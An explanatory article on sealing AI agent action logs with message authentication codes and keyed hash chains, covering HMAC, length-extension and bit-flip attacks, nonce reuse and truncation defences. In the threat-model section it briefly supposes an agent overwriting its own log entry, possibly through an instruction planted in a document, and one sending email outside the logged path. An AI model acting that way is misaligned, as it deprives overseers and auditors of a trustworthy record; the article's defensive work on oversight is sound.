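# Message authentication codes for tamper-evident, readable logs of AI agent actions

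## Agent action logs and what a seal on them can guarantee

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for example by sending email, running commands on a computer or paying an invoice. Agents do much of this unsupervised, so the organisation that runs one, its operator, usually keeps a log of what the agent did and when. People consult the log when a payment looks wrong, a customer complains or a regulator asks questions. But someone who can write to the log file can usually also change what it already contains. A message authentication code (MAC) is a long-established method for detecting such changes, and it needs little computation. It uses a secret key to compute a short value, the tag, from a record. The tag is stored beside the record, which stays readable, and anyone who holds the key can check later that the record has not changed since a keyholder sealed it.

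Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The requirement takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim about an agent. What a seal on those records can guarantee is a separate question.

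### From model to log entry

A language model only produces output, mostly text. Software called the harness turns this output into action. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, and the harness as everything except the model. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists the harness's jobs, which include controlling what input the model receives, which tools it may call, how results return to it and when the run stops.

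A tool call is one request to use one tool. The model writes out the tool's name and the arguments, such as a recipient and a message. The harness passes the call to the program that offers the tool, collects the result and adds it to what the model reads next. The model never contacts a mail server or a bank directly. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard by which programs offer tools to language models, every tool has a name and a description of the arguments it accepts. One sample request published with the protocol's July version (Model Context Protocol, 2026) calls a tool named "search" with a single argument, the query "otters". The harness also normally writes the log, with one entry per call that records the tool, the arguments, the time and the result.

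Zhao describes a firm whose document agent may read one matter folder (the file on a single legal case), summarise it and email documents. Suppose the firm also lets the agent pay invoices. One morning's work might then leave five entries:

| Entry | Time | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:05 | read_file | matter-114/contract.pdf | 18 pages |
| 2 | 10:02:40 | write_file | matter-114/summary.pdf | saved |
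| 3 | 10:03:15 | send_email | to counsel@example.org, the firm's outside counsel, attaching summary.pdf | delivered |
| 4 | 10:05:02 | read_file | matter-114/invoice-0412.pdf | 1 page |
| 5 | 10:06:30 | pay_invoice | to Harbour Translations, 1200.00 euros | paid |

Most of the log's value here is in the arguments. Without them, entry 3 shows that an email went out, but not to whom, and a seal cannot supply a field that the harness never wrote. A September 2026 draft on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets standards for the Internet, lists seven minimum fields for audit records. Zhao notes that they include the action requested but not arguments such as the recipient.

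### Who might falsify the log, and who reads it

An intruder in the firm's systems may want to erase traces of the break-in or hide a diverted payment. At first the intruder has access to the log file but not the key, and MACs work best in this situation.

The agent itself could also alter the log, since it has a tool that writes files and the log is a file. Unless the harness confines that tool to the matter folder, one call could overwrite entry 3. The model would not need a settled aim of its own to do this, because an instruction that somebody planted in a document could be enough.

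The operator is the hardest of the three to guard against, because it controls most of the defences that stop an intruder. It owns the machines, runs the harness and usually holds the key. A firm that has paid the wrong party, or emailed a client's contract to the wrong address, has a motive to alter its log. Another IETF draft, on records of agent execution, describes logs under the operator's control as "mutable by the operator". It calls for evidence that outsiders can verify without the operator's cooperation, so that the evidence can withstand scrutiny from regulators, courts and insurers.

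The log has two kinds of reader. A monitor, which may be a person or a program, reads the agent's activity while it runs and might stop the payment in entry 5 before the money moves. An auditor comes later, perhaps months later, and has only the log and whatever records other parties kept. The monitor mainly needs to understand the content quickly. The auditor needs to understand it too, but also needs some reason to believe it is what the harness wrote that morning.

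### Six properties that people run together

A vendor who calls a log "secure" or "tamper-proof" may mean any of six properties. *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, defines four of them: integrity, source authentication (here called origin), confidentiality and non-repudiation. The other two are completeness and truth of content.

*Integrity* means that a record has not changed since the harness sealed it. Suppose an administrator later tidies the payee's name in entry 5 to "Harbour Translations Ltd". Integrity has failed because the record has changed, even though the entry is still true and nobody has learned anything they should not. Most changes that matter are more harmful, but the same check applies to both, as it should, because an auditor cannot be expected to tell honest edits from dishonest ones. NIST also counts insertion and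 deletion as modifications, so checking that each entry in a log is intact is not enough, because somebody may have removed a whole entry.

*Origin* concerns who wrote the record. Suppose the harness crashes just after reading the invoice, and the administrator types entry 4 by hand from the file server's records. The entry is accurate and no one has altered it since, but its origin is false because it is presented as the harness's record when the administrator wrote it.

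*Confidentiality* means that only chosen parties can read the record. If an employee of the firm's hosting company copies the log and reads counsel's address and the invoice amount, confidentiality is lost, even though all five entries are unchanged.

*Completeness* means that every action of the relevant kind is in the log. If the agent sends a second email at 10:04, to a newspaper, by a route that the harness does not record, the log is incomplete even though its five entries are still genuine, unaltered and true. Financial auditors have long distinguished completeness from whether the recorded events happened, and Zhao applies this distinction to agents. In Zhao's hypothetical teaching example, an agent's signed log verifies and shows three external emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway, the server through which every outgoing message must pass, shows four. The agent may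 have sent the fourth outside the logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account, and the signature is equally valid in all three cases.

*Truth of content* means that an entry matches what happened. Suppose the mail server refused the message in entry 3 but the harness wrote "delivered". The log still has an entry for every action, each from the right writer and unchanged since, but entry 3 is false. A seal applied when the harness writes that entry protects it just as it would protect a true one. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by making a harness write false records, and the harness's own seal still verified.

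*Non-repudiation* means that the author of a record cannot later credibly deny writing it. Suppose the harness and an outside auditor share a secret key, and the tag on entry 5 is correct. The auditor knows she did not write the entry, so she has good reason to believe the harness did. The tag does not give a judge the same assurance, because the operator can reply that the auditor holds the same key and could have produced the tag, and nothing in the log refutes this. NIST also distinguishes the cryptographic term from the legal one, because a cryptographic mechanism can supply evidence of a record's source, but a court will weigh other factors as well.

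Of the six properties, non-repudiation depends on two others, integrity and origin, so it would also fail in the cases of the tidied payee and the hand-typed entry. Otherwise, each failure above leaves the other properties intact, and evidence for one property is not evidence for another.

### The tools

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short, fixed-length fingerprint without using a key. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly construct an input with a given fingerprint or find two inputs with the same one. A mail gateway can therefore store the fingerprint of summary.pdf and recognise the file later without keeping a copy. A fingerprint alone is a weak seal for the log, because an intruder who changes entry 5 can compute a new fingerprint and replace the old one, unless the old one is kept where the intruder can't change it.

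A shared key, or symmetric key, is a random secret that two or more parties hold. Every holder can do anything with the key that any other holder can.

A MAC takes a record and a shared key and produces a tag. Another keyholder checks the record by recomputing the tag and comparing the two. HMAC, the most widely used kind, does this with a hash function. An intruder without the key can alter entry 5 but cannot produce a matching tag. According to NIST, a MAC can establish origin only if the key is known to just one pair of parties. A MAC therefore gives integrity and, within such a pair, origin. It does not give non-repudiation because, as in the judge example above, either keyholder could have produced the tag.

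A digital signature replaces the shared key with a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and anyone may have the public key, which can only check them. If only the harness holds the private key, the auditor, the judge and the translation company can all verify entry 5, and none of them could have forged it. Signatures can therefore support non-repudiation, which MACs cannot.

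Authenticated encryption hides a record and adds a tag, which lets a keyholder check whether anyone has altered the record when decrypting it. Many such schemes also accept data that the tag protects but that stays unencrypted. A log could therefore show everyone the time and which tool the agent used, while hiding the tool's arguments.

None of these tools can show whether a log is complete or whether its contents are true. They work only on the records they receive, which don't include the email to the newspaper.

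### Encryption alone does not protect the amount

Encryption alone does not guarantee integrity, because an intruder who cannot read a log may still be able to change it in a useful way. Stream ciphers, a common type of encryption, are an example. A stream cipher uses the key to generate a long run of unpredictable bits, called the key stream, and combines it with the text one bit at a time. The result is 0 where the two bits are equal and 1 where they differ. Combining the result with the same key stream again restores the text. *Using Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) Counter Mode With IPsec Encapsulating Security Payload* (Housley, 2004) describes how to use one such cipher for Internet traffic and gives sample values for testing.

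Let the operator encrypt the log in this manner and store no tags. In the usual encoding, the character 1 is the byte 31 in hexadecimal notation and the character 9 is the byte 39, and these two bytes differ in one bit. The first byte of key stream in Housley's sample values is B7. If that byte happens to fall on the first digit of the amount in entry 5, the arithmetic runs as follows:

| | Hexadecimal | Bits |
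|---|---|---|
| The character 1, as the harness wrote it | 31 | 0011 0001 |
| Byte of the key stream | B7 | 1011 0111 |
| Encrypted byte in the log | 86 | 1000 0110 |
| Encrypted byte after the intruder flips one bit | 8E | 1000 1110 |
| Byte that the auditor decrypts, the character 9 | 39 | 0011 1001 |

The auditor now reads a payment of 9200.00 euros, and the entry decrypts with no sign of trouble. The intruder did not have the key or the value B7, and needed to know only the digit's position, which a fixed log format reveals, and the digit itself, which anyone who has seen the invoice knows. A wrong guess at the digit could give the change away, since the same flip turns a 2 into a colon.

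Housley calls this kind of forgery "trivial" and therefore forbids using the cipher without a companion authentication function, for which HMAC is his likely choice. If the harness had stored a tag over the encrypted entry, the flipped bit would have made the check fail. Some other encryption methods turn an altered passage into gibberish, which a careful reader may notice but a program that looks only for an amount may not. Successful decryption alone never proves that a record is genuine.

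Secrecy and integrity are thus separate properties of a log. An encrypted log may still be open to alteration, and tags can expose alteration in a plain-text log. Plain text with tags seems the natural choice for agents, because monitors and auditors have to read what the agents do. Its usefulness depends on the answers to two questions. The first is whether a tag can make a readable log trustworthy when an intruder may steal the key, an agent may act outside the log, and the operator may hold both the log and the key. The second is when a monitor must be able to read an agent's traffic, since others may be able to read whatever the monitor can.

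## How a message authentication code is computed and checked

To seal entry 5, the payment to Harbour Translations, the harness runs the entry's text and a key through a public procedure, keeping only the key secret. *HMAC* (Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti, 1997) describes the procedure that most systems now use, which needs only an ordinary hash function.

### The steps, with a published example

SHA-256 is a hash function that processes its input in blocks of 64 bytes and returns 32 bytes. With SHA-256, HMAC takes five steps:

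1. Bring the key to exactly 64 bytes by adding zeros at the end. If the key is longer than 64 bytes, hash it first.
2. Combine the padded key with the byte 36 (in hexadecimal), repeated 64 times. This is the same bit-by-bit combination that stream ciphers use. The result is the inner key.
3. Hash the inner key followed by the message.
4. Combine the padded key with the byte 5C, repeated 64 times, to get the outer key.
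5. Hash the outer key followed by the result of step 3. The output is the tag.

As a formula:

HMAC(K, m) = H( (K′ ⊕ opad) ‖ H( (K′ ⊕ ipad) ‖ m ) )

Here H is the hash function, K the key, K′ the padded key and m the message. ipad is the byte 36 repeated, opad is the byte 5C repeated, ⊕ is the bit-by-bit combination, and ‖ joins two strings end to end.

In the Internet standards document RFC 4231, Nystrom (2005) published sample inputs and tags against which programmers can test their code. In one of them the key is the word "Jefe" and the message is "what do ya want for nothing?":

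| | Bytes (hexadecimal) |
|---|---|
| Key | 4A 65 66 65 |
| Padded key | 4A 65 66 65, then 60 bytes of 00 |
| Inner key | 7C 53 50 53, then 60 bytes of 36 |
| Input to the first hash | the inner key and the 28 bytes of the message, 92 bytes in all |
| Outer key | 16 39 3A 39, then 60 bytes of 5C |
| Input to the second hash | the outer key and the 32 bytes from the first hash, 96 bytes in all |
| Tag | 5BDCC146 BF60754E 6A042426 089575C7 5A003F08 9D273983 9DEC58B9 64EC3843 |

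Three independent implementations agreed on these values, so a harness whose code gives any other tag for this input has a bug.

An auditor with the same key checks an entry by repeating the five steps and comparing her result with the stored tag. If the two differ at all, the entry or the tag has changed, or she has the wrong key. A program that checks tags on request should always compare all 32 bytes before answering. If it stops at the first wrong byte, it takes slightly longer the more leading bytes are right, and an intruder who can measure the delay can work out a tag one byte at a time, in at most 8,192 tries (256 for each of the 32 bytes).

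The inner and outer keys each fill one block, so a harness that seals many entries can process those two blocks once and store the intermediate results. Krawczyk and colleagues warn that the stored values need the same protection as the key. Anyone who copies them can produce valid tags without learning the key.

### Why HMAC hashes twice

A simpler design would join the key and the message and hash them once, but this fails with SHA-256 because of how the function works internally. SHA-256 keeps a 32-byte state that changes with each block of input, and the state after the last block is the hash. The function fills the last block by adding the byte 0x80, some zeros, and eight bytes that give the input's length.

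Suppose the harness used this design with a 32-byte key, and entry 5 is 70 bytes long. The key and entry total 102 bytes, and 26 bytes of padding bring them to 128, which is two full blocks. The tag in the log is then the state of SHA-256 after those two blocks. An intruder can load that state into his own copy of SHA-256 and continue hashing with text of his choice, such as a second payee field that names his own company. This produces a valid tag for a longer entry, made up of the original 70 bytes, the 26 bytes of padding and the added text. He needs to know the length of the key, which is easy to guess, but not the key itself. A person might notice the odd bytes in the middle of the entry, but a program that takes the last value of any repeated field would report the new payee.

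This is a length-extension attack, and the second hash in HMAC stops it. The state after the message is the output of the first hash, which never appears in the log. Extending the second hash also fails, because a verifier always gives it exactly 96 bytes of input.

Putting the key after the message would also prevent extension, but it has another weakness. An attacker who finds two messages that bring the hash function to the same state could get a tag for one and use it for the other. The attacker could search for such a pair in advance on their own machines, because the search doesn't involve the key. In HMAC the secret inner key comes first, so an outsider cannot run this search alone. That helps explain why HMAC has held up better than some of the hash functions it uses. Researchers can easily find two messages with the same MD5 hash, but those collisions have not led to a practical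 forgery against HMAC with MD5. Bellare later proved that HMAC does not need a collision-resistant hash function as long as the step that processes each block is unpredictable to anyone without the key, but new designs should still avoid MD5.

### What "unforgeable" means

Cryptographers define the security of a MAC by a game. A referee picks a random key and keeps it secret. The attacker chooses messages one at a time and receives the correct tag for each, so each choice can depend on the tags he has already seen. At the end he produces a tag for a message he has not submitted, and he wins if the tag is correct. A MAC is unforgeable if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning.

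The assumption that an attacker can choose messages is realistic for agent logs. Anyone who sends the law firm an invoice chooses some of the text that the harness will tag, and an intruder who can read the log then sees the tags.

The game also leaves out some attacks on logs. An attacker wins only with a new message, so copying entry 5 with its tag and pasting both further down doesn't count as a win, and neither does deleting entry 5. Numbering the entries exposes the copy, but exposing deletions requires links between entries.

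Against a good MAC, an attacker without the key can do no better than guess. If the tag has t bits and the attacker gets q tries, the chance that any of them succeeds is at most

q / 2^t

A 32-bit tag has 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possible values. An attacker has a one in 4.3 billion chance of guessing the right tag in one try, and about a one in 4,300 chance in a million tries. At a thousand tries a second, the attacker would get through every possible tag for one message in 50 days. With a 256-bit tag, an attacker who made a trillion tries a second for ten billion years would have a chance of about 3 in 10^48.

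The attacker cannot tell whether a guess is right without an answer from someone who has the key. An auditor who finds even one bad tag in a log will investigate, so guessing is a poor strategy against her even when the tags are short. An automatic service that answers "valid" or "invalid" without limiting the number of queries is much more vulnerable to guessing. Designers do shorten tags, which Krawczyk and colleagues call "a well-known practice", and one of Nystrom's examples cuts the tag to 128 bits. In an agent log, this saves 16 bytes per entry, which matters little when an entry may be several hundred bytes long.

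An intruder with one entry and its tag can also try to guess the key on his own computer without anyone noticing. There are only about 7.3 million four-letter keys like "Jefe", counting capitals and small letters, and a laptop can try them all in seconds. The bound above therefore assumes a key that a computer chose at random. A key of 32 random bytes has too many possible values to search.

### What the tag has to cover

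A tag protects only the bytes that went into it. If the harness leaves a field out, an intruder can change that field freely and the check will still succeed:

| Field | What an intruder could do if the tag did not cover it |
|---|---|
| Agent and session | Move a genuine payment from another agent's log, or from last week's, into this one |
| Sequence number | Paste in a second copy of entry 5, so that the firm seems to have paid twice |
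| Time | Date the email in entry 3 to before the client withdrew permission to share the contract |
| Tool | Turn the write_file in entry 2 into a read_file |
| Full arguments | Change the payee, or the address that received the summary |
| Result | Change "paid" to "refused" |

"Full arguments" includes the contents of files. Entry 3 contains the filename summary.pdf, but a tag computed over the name alone would still verify if somebody replaced the file. The harness can include the file's SHA-256 fingerprint in the entry, which adds 32 bytes regardless of the file's size.

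The entry also needs a key identifier, so that a verifier with several keys knows which to use. The tag should cover this identifier too, but an intruder who steals a test system's key can still write an entry that names that key and compute a correct tag for it. The verifier therefore needs her own list of which keys may seal each agent's entries, and during which periods. She should reject any entry the list doesn't allow, even if its tag is correct. The list should also fix the algorithm and tag length for each key, or an intruder might get the verifier's program to accept a tag as short as 32 bits.

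The harness does not know the result of an action until the action is over. If it crashes after the bank has accepted the payment but before writing entry 5, the log has no record of the payment. A harness can avoid this by writing two entries, one with the arguments before it passes on the call and one with the result afterwards, each with its own tag. An auditor who finds a request without a result then knows which call to investigate.

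### One tag, two meanings

HMAC takes a string of bytes, but a log entry is a set of fields, so the harness needs a rule for converting the fields into bytes. Suppose it joins them with nothing in between. If entry 5 pays 1200.00 on invoice 0412, the harness tags the string "04121200.00". Invoice 041 and a sum of 21200.00 give the same string, so an intruder can move the boundary between the two fields in the log and the old tag will still be valid. This does not break HMAC, because the tagged string is unchanged and so does not count as a new message in the game.

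A separator such as a comma helps only if no field can contain a comma. That is hard to ensure in an agent log, because outsiders write much of the text, including email subjects and the names on invoices. Putting each field's length in front of it is safer. The true entry then becomes "4:04127:1200.00" and the altered one becomes "3:0418:21200.00", so the true entry's tag does not match the altered entry.

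Many harnesses store entries as JSON, a common text format that writes each field as a name and a value. JSON marks the boundaries between fields clearly but causes two other problems. First, the same record can be written in many ways, because the order of the fields may vary, spaces are optional, and 1200, 1200.0 and 1.2e3 are all the same number. If a database reads an entry and writes it out again with its fields in another order, the tag no longer matches and the auditor gets a false alarm. The second and more dangerous problem is that two programs can read the same text differently. If an entry contains the field "amount" twice, first with 1200 and then with 9200, some programs take the first value and others the last. The payment program might send 9200 euros while the auditor's screen shows 1200, even though both programs read the same bytes with the same valid tag.

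The remedy is a canonical encoding, which gives each record exactly one string of bytes and never gives two records the same string. For JSON, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme of 2020 sorts the fields by name, removes optional spaces and fixes one way to write each number and piece of text. It limits the precision of numbers, so long account numbers should be stored as text. A harness can also prevent the false alarms without a canonical form by storing the exact bytes it tagged and never rewriting them. Even then, every program that reads the log has to reject an entry with a repeated field, because two programs could interpret the same bytes differently.

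### Other algorithms

There are several alternatives to HMAC. KMAC is based on SHA-3, a newer hash function whose output does not reveal its whole internal state, so KMAC needs no second hash. CMAC uses a block cipher, normally AES, the most common encryption algorithm. It encrypts the first 16 bytes of the message, combines the result with the next 16, encrypts again, and so on to the end. GMAC and Poly1305 treat the message as a series of large numbers and do arithmetic on them, which is very fast.

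As a small example, suppose the tag of a one-number message is computed by multiplying the message by 7, adding 30, and taking the remainder after division by 101. The key supplies the multiplier, 7, and the mask, 30, and both are secret. The message 12 gives 114, so its tag is 13. This arithmetic is fragile if a mask is reused, so each message should have a fresh one. To get a fresh mask, the harness feeds in a nonce, a number that it must never use twice with the same key.

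If the harness uses a nonce twice, the mask repeats. The message 15 then gives 135, which leaves a remainder of 34. An intruder who sees both messages and both tags can divide the difference between the tags, 21, by the difference between the messages, 3, to get the multiplier, 7, and then work out the mask. With both values, the intruder can tag any message under that nonce. GMAC keeps the same multiplier until the key changes, so a single repeated nonce can eventually expose every entry sealed with that key to forgery. Poly1305, as usually paired with the ChaCha20 cipher, derives a new multiplier from each nonce, which limits the damage to the entries that share the nonce.

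Nonces do repeat in practice. An operator may restore a harness from a backup, which returns its nonce counter to an earlier value, or start two copies of a harness with the same key. HMAC, KMAC and CMAC do not need a nonce, so these accidents do not weaken their tags.

The algorithms also differ in what they allow someone with the key to do. A keyholder can always compute a correct tag for a new entry. Finding a second entry that fits an old tag should be harder, which matters if an outsider has kept a copy of the old tag to hold the operator to the original entry. With the arithmetic above, it is easy. If a message has two numbers, the tag is 49 times the first plus 7 times the second plus the mask. Raising the first number by 1 and lowering the second by 7 leaves the tag unchanged, so 12 and 15 have the same tag as 13 and 8. With CMAC, the keyholder can run AES backwards from the tag to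 calculate a 16-byte block that makes a false entry fit. The block looks random, but a log usually has a field where random bytes would look normal, such as a request number. With HMAC-SHA-256 and a full tag, finding a second entry to fit a given old tag would take about 2^256 computations. A keyholder who chooses both entries before sealing either needs only about 2^128, which is still out of reach. Shortening the tag to 128 bits reduces this second figure to about 2^64, which a rich organisation could manage.

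| MAC | Speed on long messages | If a nonce repeats | Can a keyholder find two messages with one tag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMAC-SHA-256 | Moderate, faster with hardware support | Needs no nonce | No, with a full tag |
| KMAC | Usually slower than HMAC in software | Needs no nonce | No, with a tag of 256 bits or more |
| CMAC with AES | Moderate, since each block has to wait for the one before | Needs no nonce | Yes, at once |
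| GMAC with AES | Very fast with hardware support | An intruder can forge entries throughout the life of the key | Yes, at once |
| Poly1305 with ChaCha20 | Very fast even without special hardware | An intruder can forge entries under that nonce | Yes, after a few tries |

Speed matters little here. For a 300-byte entry, HMAC-SHA-256 hashes eight 64-byte blocks, or 512 bytes. Even at 100 megabytes a second, this takes about five microseconds, while the model may take seconds to decide on the action. GMAC and Poly1305 suit network traffic, where every packet needs a tag and nobody keeps the packets. For a log that people may dispute years later, HMAC-SHA-256 with the full 256-bit tag is the better default, and KMAC is a reasonable alternative.

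### HMAC's status and the December 2026 announcement

NIST has proposed to withdraw the current US standard for HMAC, FIPS 198-1 (NIST, 2008), for administrative reasons. It considers the text outdated, partly because it lacks the block sizes for SHA-3, and thinks the material belongs in another series of publications. Comments on the proposal closed on 23 July 2025. The draft replacement, *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* (Sönmez Turan and Brandão, 2024), takes over the HMAC specification from FIPS 198-1 and adds requirements from NIST's earlier guidance on hash functions. It was still a draft in April 2026. NIST plans to publish the final version at the same time as it withdraws FIPS 198-1.

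In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses lie "in the underlying mathematics" but pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer methods that should withstand quantum computers. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, and both are moving their own systems to the NIST standards by the first half of 2027. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so readers cannot tell from the statement whether HMAC is affected.

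Other evidence points to public-key methods, the kind that digital signatures use. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) had told operators of sensitive US government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, and had listed older algorithms to look for. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that the list includes most elliptic curves, a family of public-key methods, but leaves out the older RSA. He concluded that curves of the common 256-bit size are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin gives a similar reading and stresses that the actual risk is unknown. HMAC is not on the list either, but this is weak evidence that it is sound, because the NSA was asking about key exchange, signatures and certificates,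 and a MAC would not have appeared under those headings.

How HMAC is built gives better reasons for confidence. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, argues that ciphers, hash functions and MACs lack the tidy mathematical structure that makes public-key methods open to clever attacks. SHA-256 mixes its input through many rounds of simple operations that do not combine into anything simpler, and researchers have spent thousands of hours looking for attacks on designs of this kind. Aumasson helped design a well-known family of hash functions, so he knows the field but also has a stake in it. He wrote in July, before the December announcement, and AI systems have since solved problems that many experts thought safe. Still, the results published so far fit his view. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an improved attack on a weakened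 version of AES, which according to Aumasson had seven rounds instead of the full ten. The attack does not threaten AES as people use it, so it does not threaten CMAC or GMAC either.

The December findings could still matter for a log sealed with HMAC because of how its key was shared. If the harness and the auditor agreed on the key over a connection that relied on a 256-bit elliptic curve, someone who recorded that connection might later recover the key and forge entries with it. Valsorda warns that such recordings may become readable much sooner than people expected. An operator can deal with this now by moving those connections to post-quantum key exchange and then issuing new HMAC keys.

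A log that has to last ten years also needs an algorithm that is still secure when somebody checks the log. If SHA-256 were broken in 2033, an auditor who first opened the log in 2034 could not distinguish a tag made in 2026 from a recent forgery. An operator who learns of a weakness early enough can use a newer algorithm to add a second tag to every old entry while the first tag can still be trusted.

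## Linking entries to expose deletion, reordering and a missing end

Suppose the harness tags each of the five entries separately, and an intruder deletes entry 3, the email to outside counsel. The other four tags are still correct, so an auditor who checks each one finds nothing wrong. If each tag also covers a sequence number, the auditor can see that the log jumps from 2 to 4, but this doesn't prove a deletion, because a harness that skips a number after a restart leaves the same gap. Sequence numbers also fail if the harness uses one twice. For example, restoring the harness from a backup made after entry 3 may produce two versions of entries 4 and 5, all with correct tags, and an intruder can then choose either version of each entry.

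### The chained tag

The usual remedy is to make each tag cover the tag before it:

T(n) = HMAC(K, n ‖ entry(n) ‖ T(n−1))

K is the key, n is the sequence number, and T(0) is a fixed starting value, such as the session's identifier. The harness must still encode the parts so that the boundaries between them are clear. Tag 5 depends on tag 4, which depends on tag 3, and so on, so the 32 bytes of tag 5 depend on the whole morning's log.

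*Safety Does Not Compose* (2026), a paper on agents that run in long loops, proves that nobody without the key can alter the entries in such a chain unnoticed. Suppose an intruder presents a log that passes the check but first differs from the harness's own at entry 3. The harness has tagged only one input with the number 3, and the intruder's input is different. The intruder has therefore produced a correct tag for a new message, which an unforgeable MAC rules out. The argument assumes that the harness never uses a number twice. After the restored backup it does, so entry 3 has two valid continuations. The intruder can present either but can no longer mix them.

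The auditor starts at entry 1 and keeps track of the number and the previous tag that she expects. Four kinds of tampering stop her at these points:

| Tampering | What the auditor finds | Where the check stops |
|---|---|---|
| The intruder changes the recipient in entry 3 | The tag she computes differs from the stored tag 3 | Entry 3 |
| He deletes entry 3 | Entry 4 follows entry 2, and its tag covers tag 3 instead of tag 2 | Entry 4 |
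| He swaps entries 3 and 4 | Number 4 appears where she expects 3, and its tag doesn't fit there | Entry 4, now in third place |
| He inserts an invented entry after entry 2 | The new entry has no correct tag, because he lacks the key | The invented entry |

She can then resume after the break, using the stored tags. In the first case entries 4 and 5 still pass, because tag 4 covers the original tag 3, which the intruder left in the file. She then knows the damage is confined to entry 3. If a backup contains another version of that entry, she can test it against tag 3. The checker in *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' tool calls from a separate machine, also distinguishes a gap in the numbers, a wrong link to the previous entry and a changed entry, which gives an investigator a place to start.

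### A chain without a key

The log in *aiAuthZ* is a plain hash chain, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one, computed without a key. Anyone can check the chain, but an intruder who can rewrite the file can also recompute the fingerprints. After changing the recipient in entry 3, for example, the intruder computes new fingerprints for entries 3, 4 and 5, and the altered log passes every check. Recomputing even a million entries would take only seconds.

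Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) state this limit for the log in *BioFirewall*, their system for screening agents' plans for editing genomes. Without a key, the chain detects accidental damage and tampering by people with limited access, but not a rewrite by whoever controls the storage. With a key, it also detects a rewrite by an intruder who can write to the storage but doesn't have the key. The key does not help against an operator who has both it and write access.

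Tests can make a plain chain look stronger than it is. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions, and the plain chain exposed edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed only those at the last entry, because no later entry held its fingerprint. But the simulated attacker left all the later fingerprints unchanged, and one who recomputed them would have escaped the chain's check at all ten positions. The full system also publishes fingerprints on a public blockchain, where an intruder cannot replace them.

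### A log that ends too early

A keyed chain protects the content of its last entry, which has its own tag, but it doesn't show whether later entries have been deleted. An intruder who wants to hide the payment can delete entry 5. The remaining four entries are identical to the log as it stood at 10:06, and their tags are correct. He can remove any number of entries from the end this way, because the entries before the cut still form a valid chain. HMAC's strength doesn't prevent this, because he doesn't need to forge a tag.

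Removing entries from the end of a log is called truncation. *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (Ma and Tsudik, 2008) points out that truncation is useful to intruders because the newest entries are the most likely to record the break-in. The paper found that the leading designs of the time, by Bellare and Yee and by Schneier and Kelsey, were vulnerable to it. Defences against truncation give the auditor a separate reason to expect more entries than she sees.

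The harness can regularly save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the latest entry's number and tag, in a place the intruder cannot change. Zhou (2026) tested this in *CATP*, a logging tool for coding agents, using a chain of 600 entries with a checkpoint at entry 400. The checkpoint exposed the loss when Zhou cut the log to 350 entries, but a log cut to 550 passed because the checkpoint covered only entries up to 400. More frequent checkpoints leave fewer recent entries unprotected, and *Safety Does Not Compose* makes one in every iteration of the agent's loop. For robots, *AuthGuard-R* (2026) suggests one after every privileged action where the risk is high, and one per mission in a low-risk simulator.

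The location of the copy also matters, because an intruder who finds it on the same disk as the log can replace both with older versions. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on limits for agent harnesses, ranks a value on the operator's terminal as weak evidence, a value in an append-only build log as stronger, and a countersignature from a service outside the agent's reach as strongest.

The harness can end each session with an entry that gives the total count of entries. If a log lacks this closing entry, someone may have deleted its end, but the session may also still be running, or a crash may have prevented the harness from writing the entry. Bellare and Yee's design adds a count at the end of every period, such as an hour. An intruder can still remove the current period, or several whole periods with their counts, without detection unless the auditor knows how many periods to expect. In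 Ma and Tsudik's scheme, the logging machine registers each new log with a trusted server so that an intruder who deletes the entire log cannot claim that it never existed.

If the steps of a run are known in advance, a fixed list of them can serve the same purpose. In *Bounded Loops*, a listed step without a final receipt reveals the missing end, provided the intruder cannot change the list. This method suits a fixed sequence of tasks better than an agent that decides for itself whether to pay an invoice.

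The harness can also write an entry called a heartbeat every minute, even when the agent does nothing. If the auditor copies the log at 10:30 and it ends at 10:04, 26 heartbeats are missing. A 300-byte heartbeat every minute adds about 430 kilobytes a day. Ma and Tsudik objected that logging at a fixed rate wastes the machine's resources, but this is a small amount for an agent log.

The weak point is the time between heartbeats. Suppose the intruder deletes the payment entry at 10:06:45 and restarts the harness before 10:07. If the harness reads its latest number and tag from the log file, it continues from the shortened log and writes the next heartbeat on time. Without the restart, the harness would have continued from the deleted entry's tag, and the next link would have failed. A harness should compare the file with a checkpoint before resuming.

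Ma and Tsudik proposed keeping a single tag that covers all entries. With each new entry, the harness updates the tag, erases the old one and changes the key. An intruder who removes entry 5 then needs the tag for the first four entries, which the harness has erased. If a check fails, the auditor learns only that something is wrong somewhere in the log. Keeping a tag for each entry as well would help her find the fault, but in the basic scheme it would also let an intruder rebuild the combined tag for a shorter log.

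An intruder who was already watching at 10:05 could have copied the file and its tag then, and could now put both back. In *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack*, Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li (2019) studied insiders who watch the log as it grows and try to return it to an earlier state. They found existing schemes insecure against such an attacker, even on machines with some protected memory, and proposed using a pair of keys that change at different rates.

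### A test that left out the end

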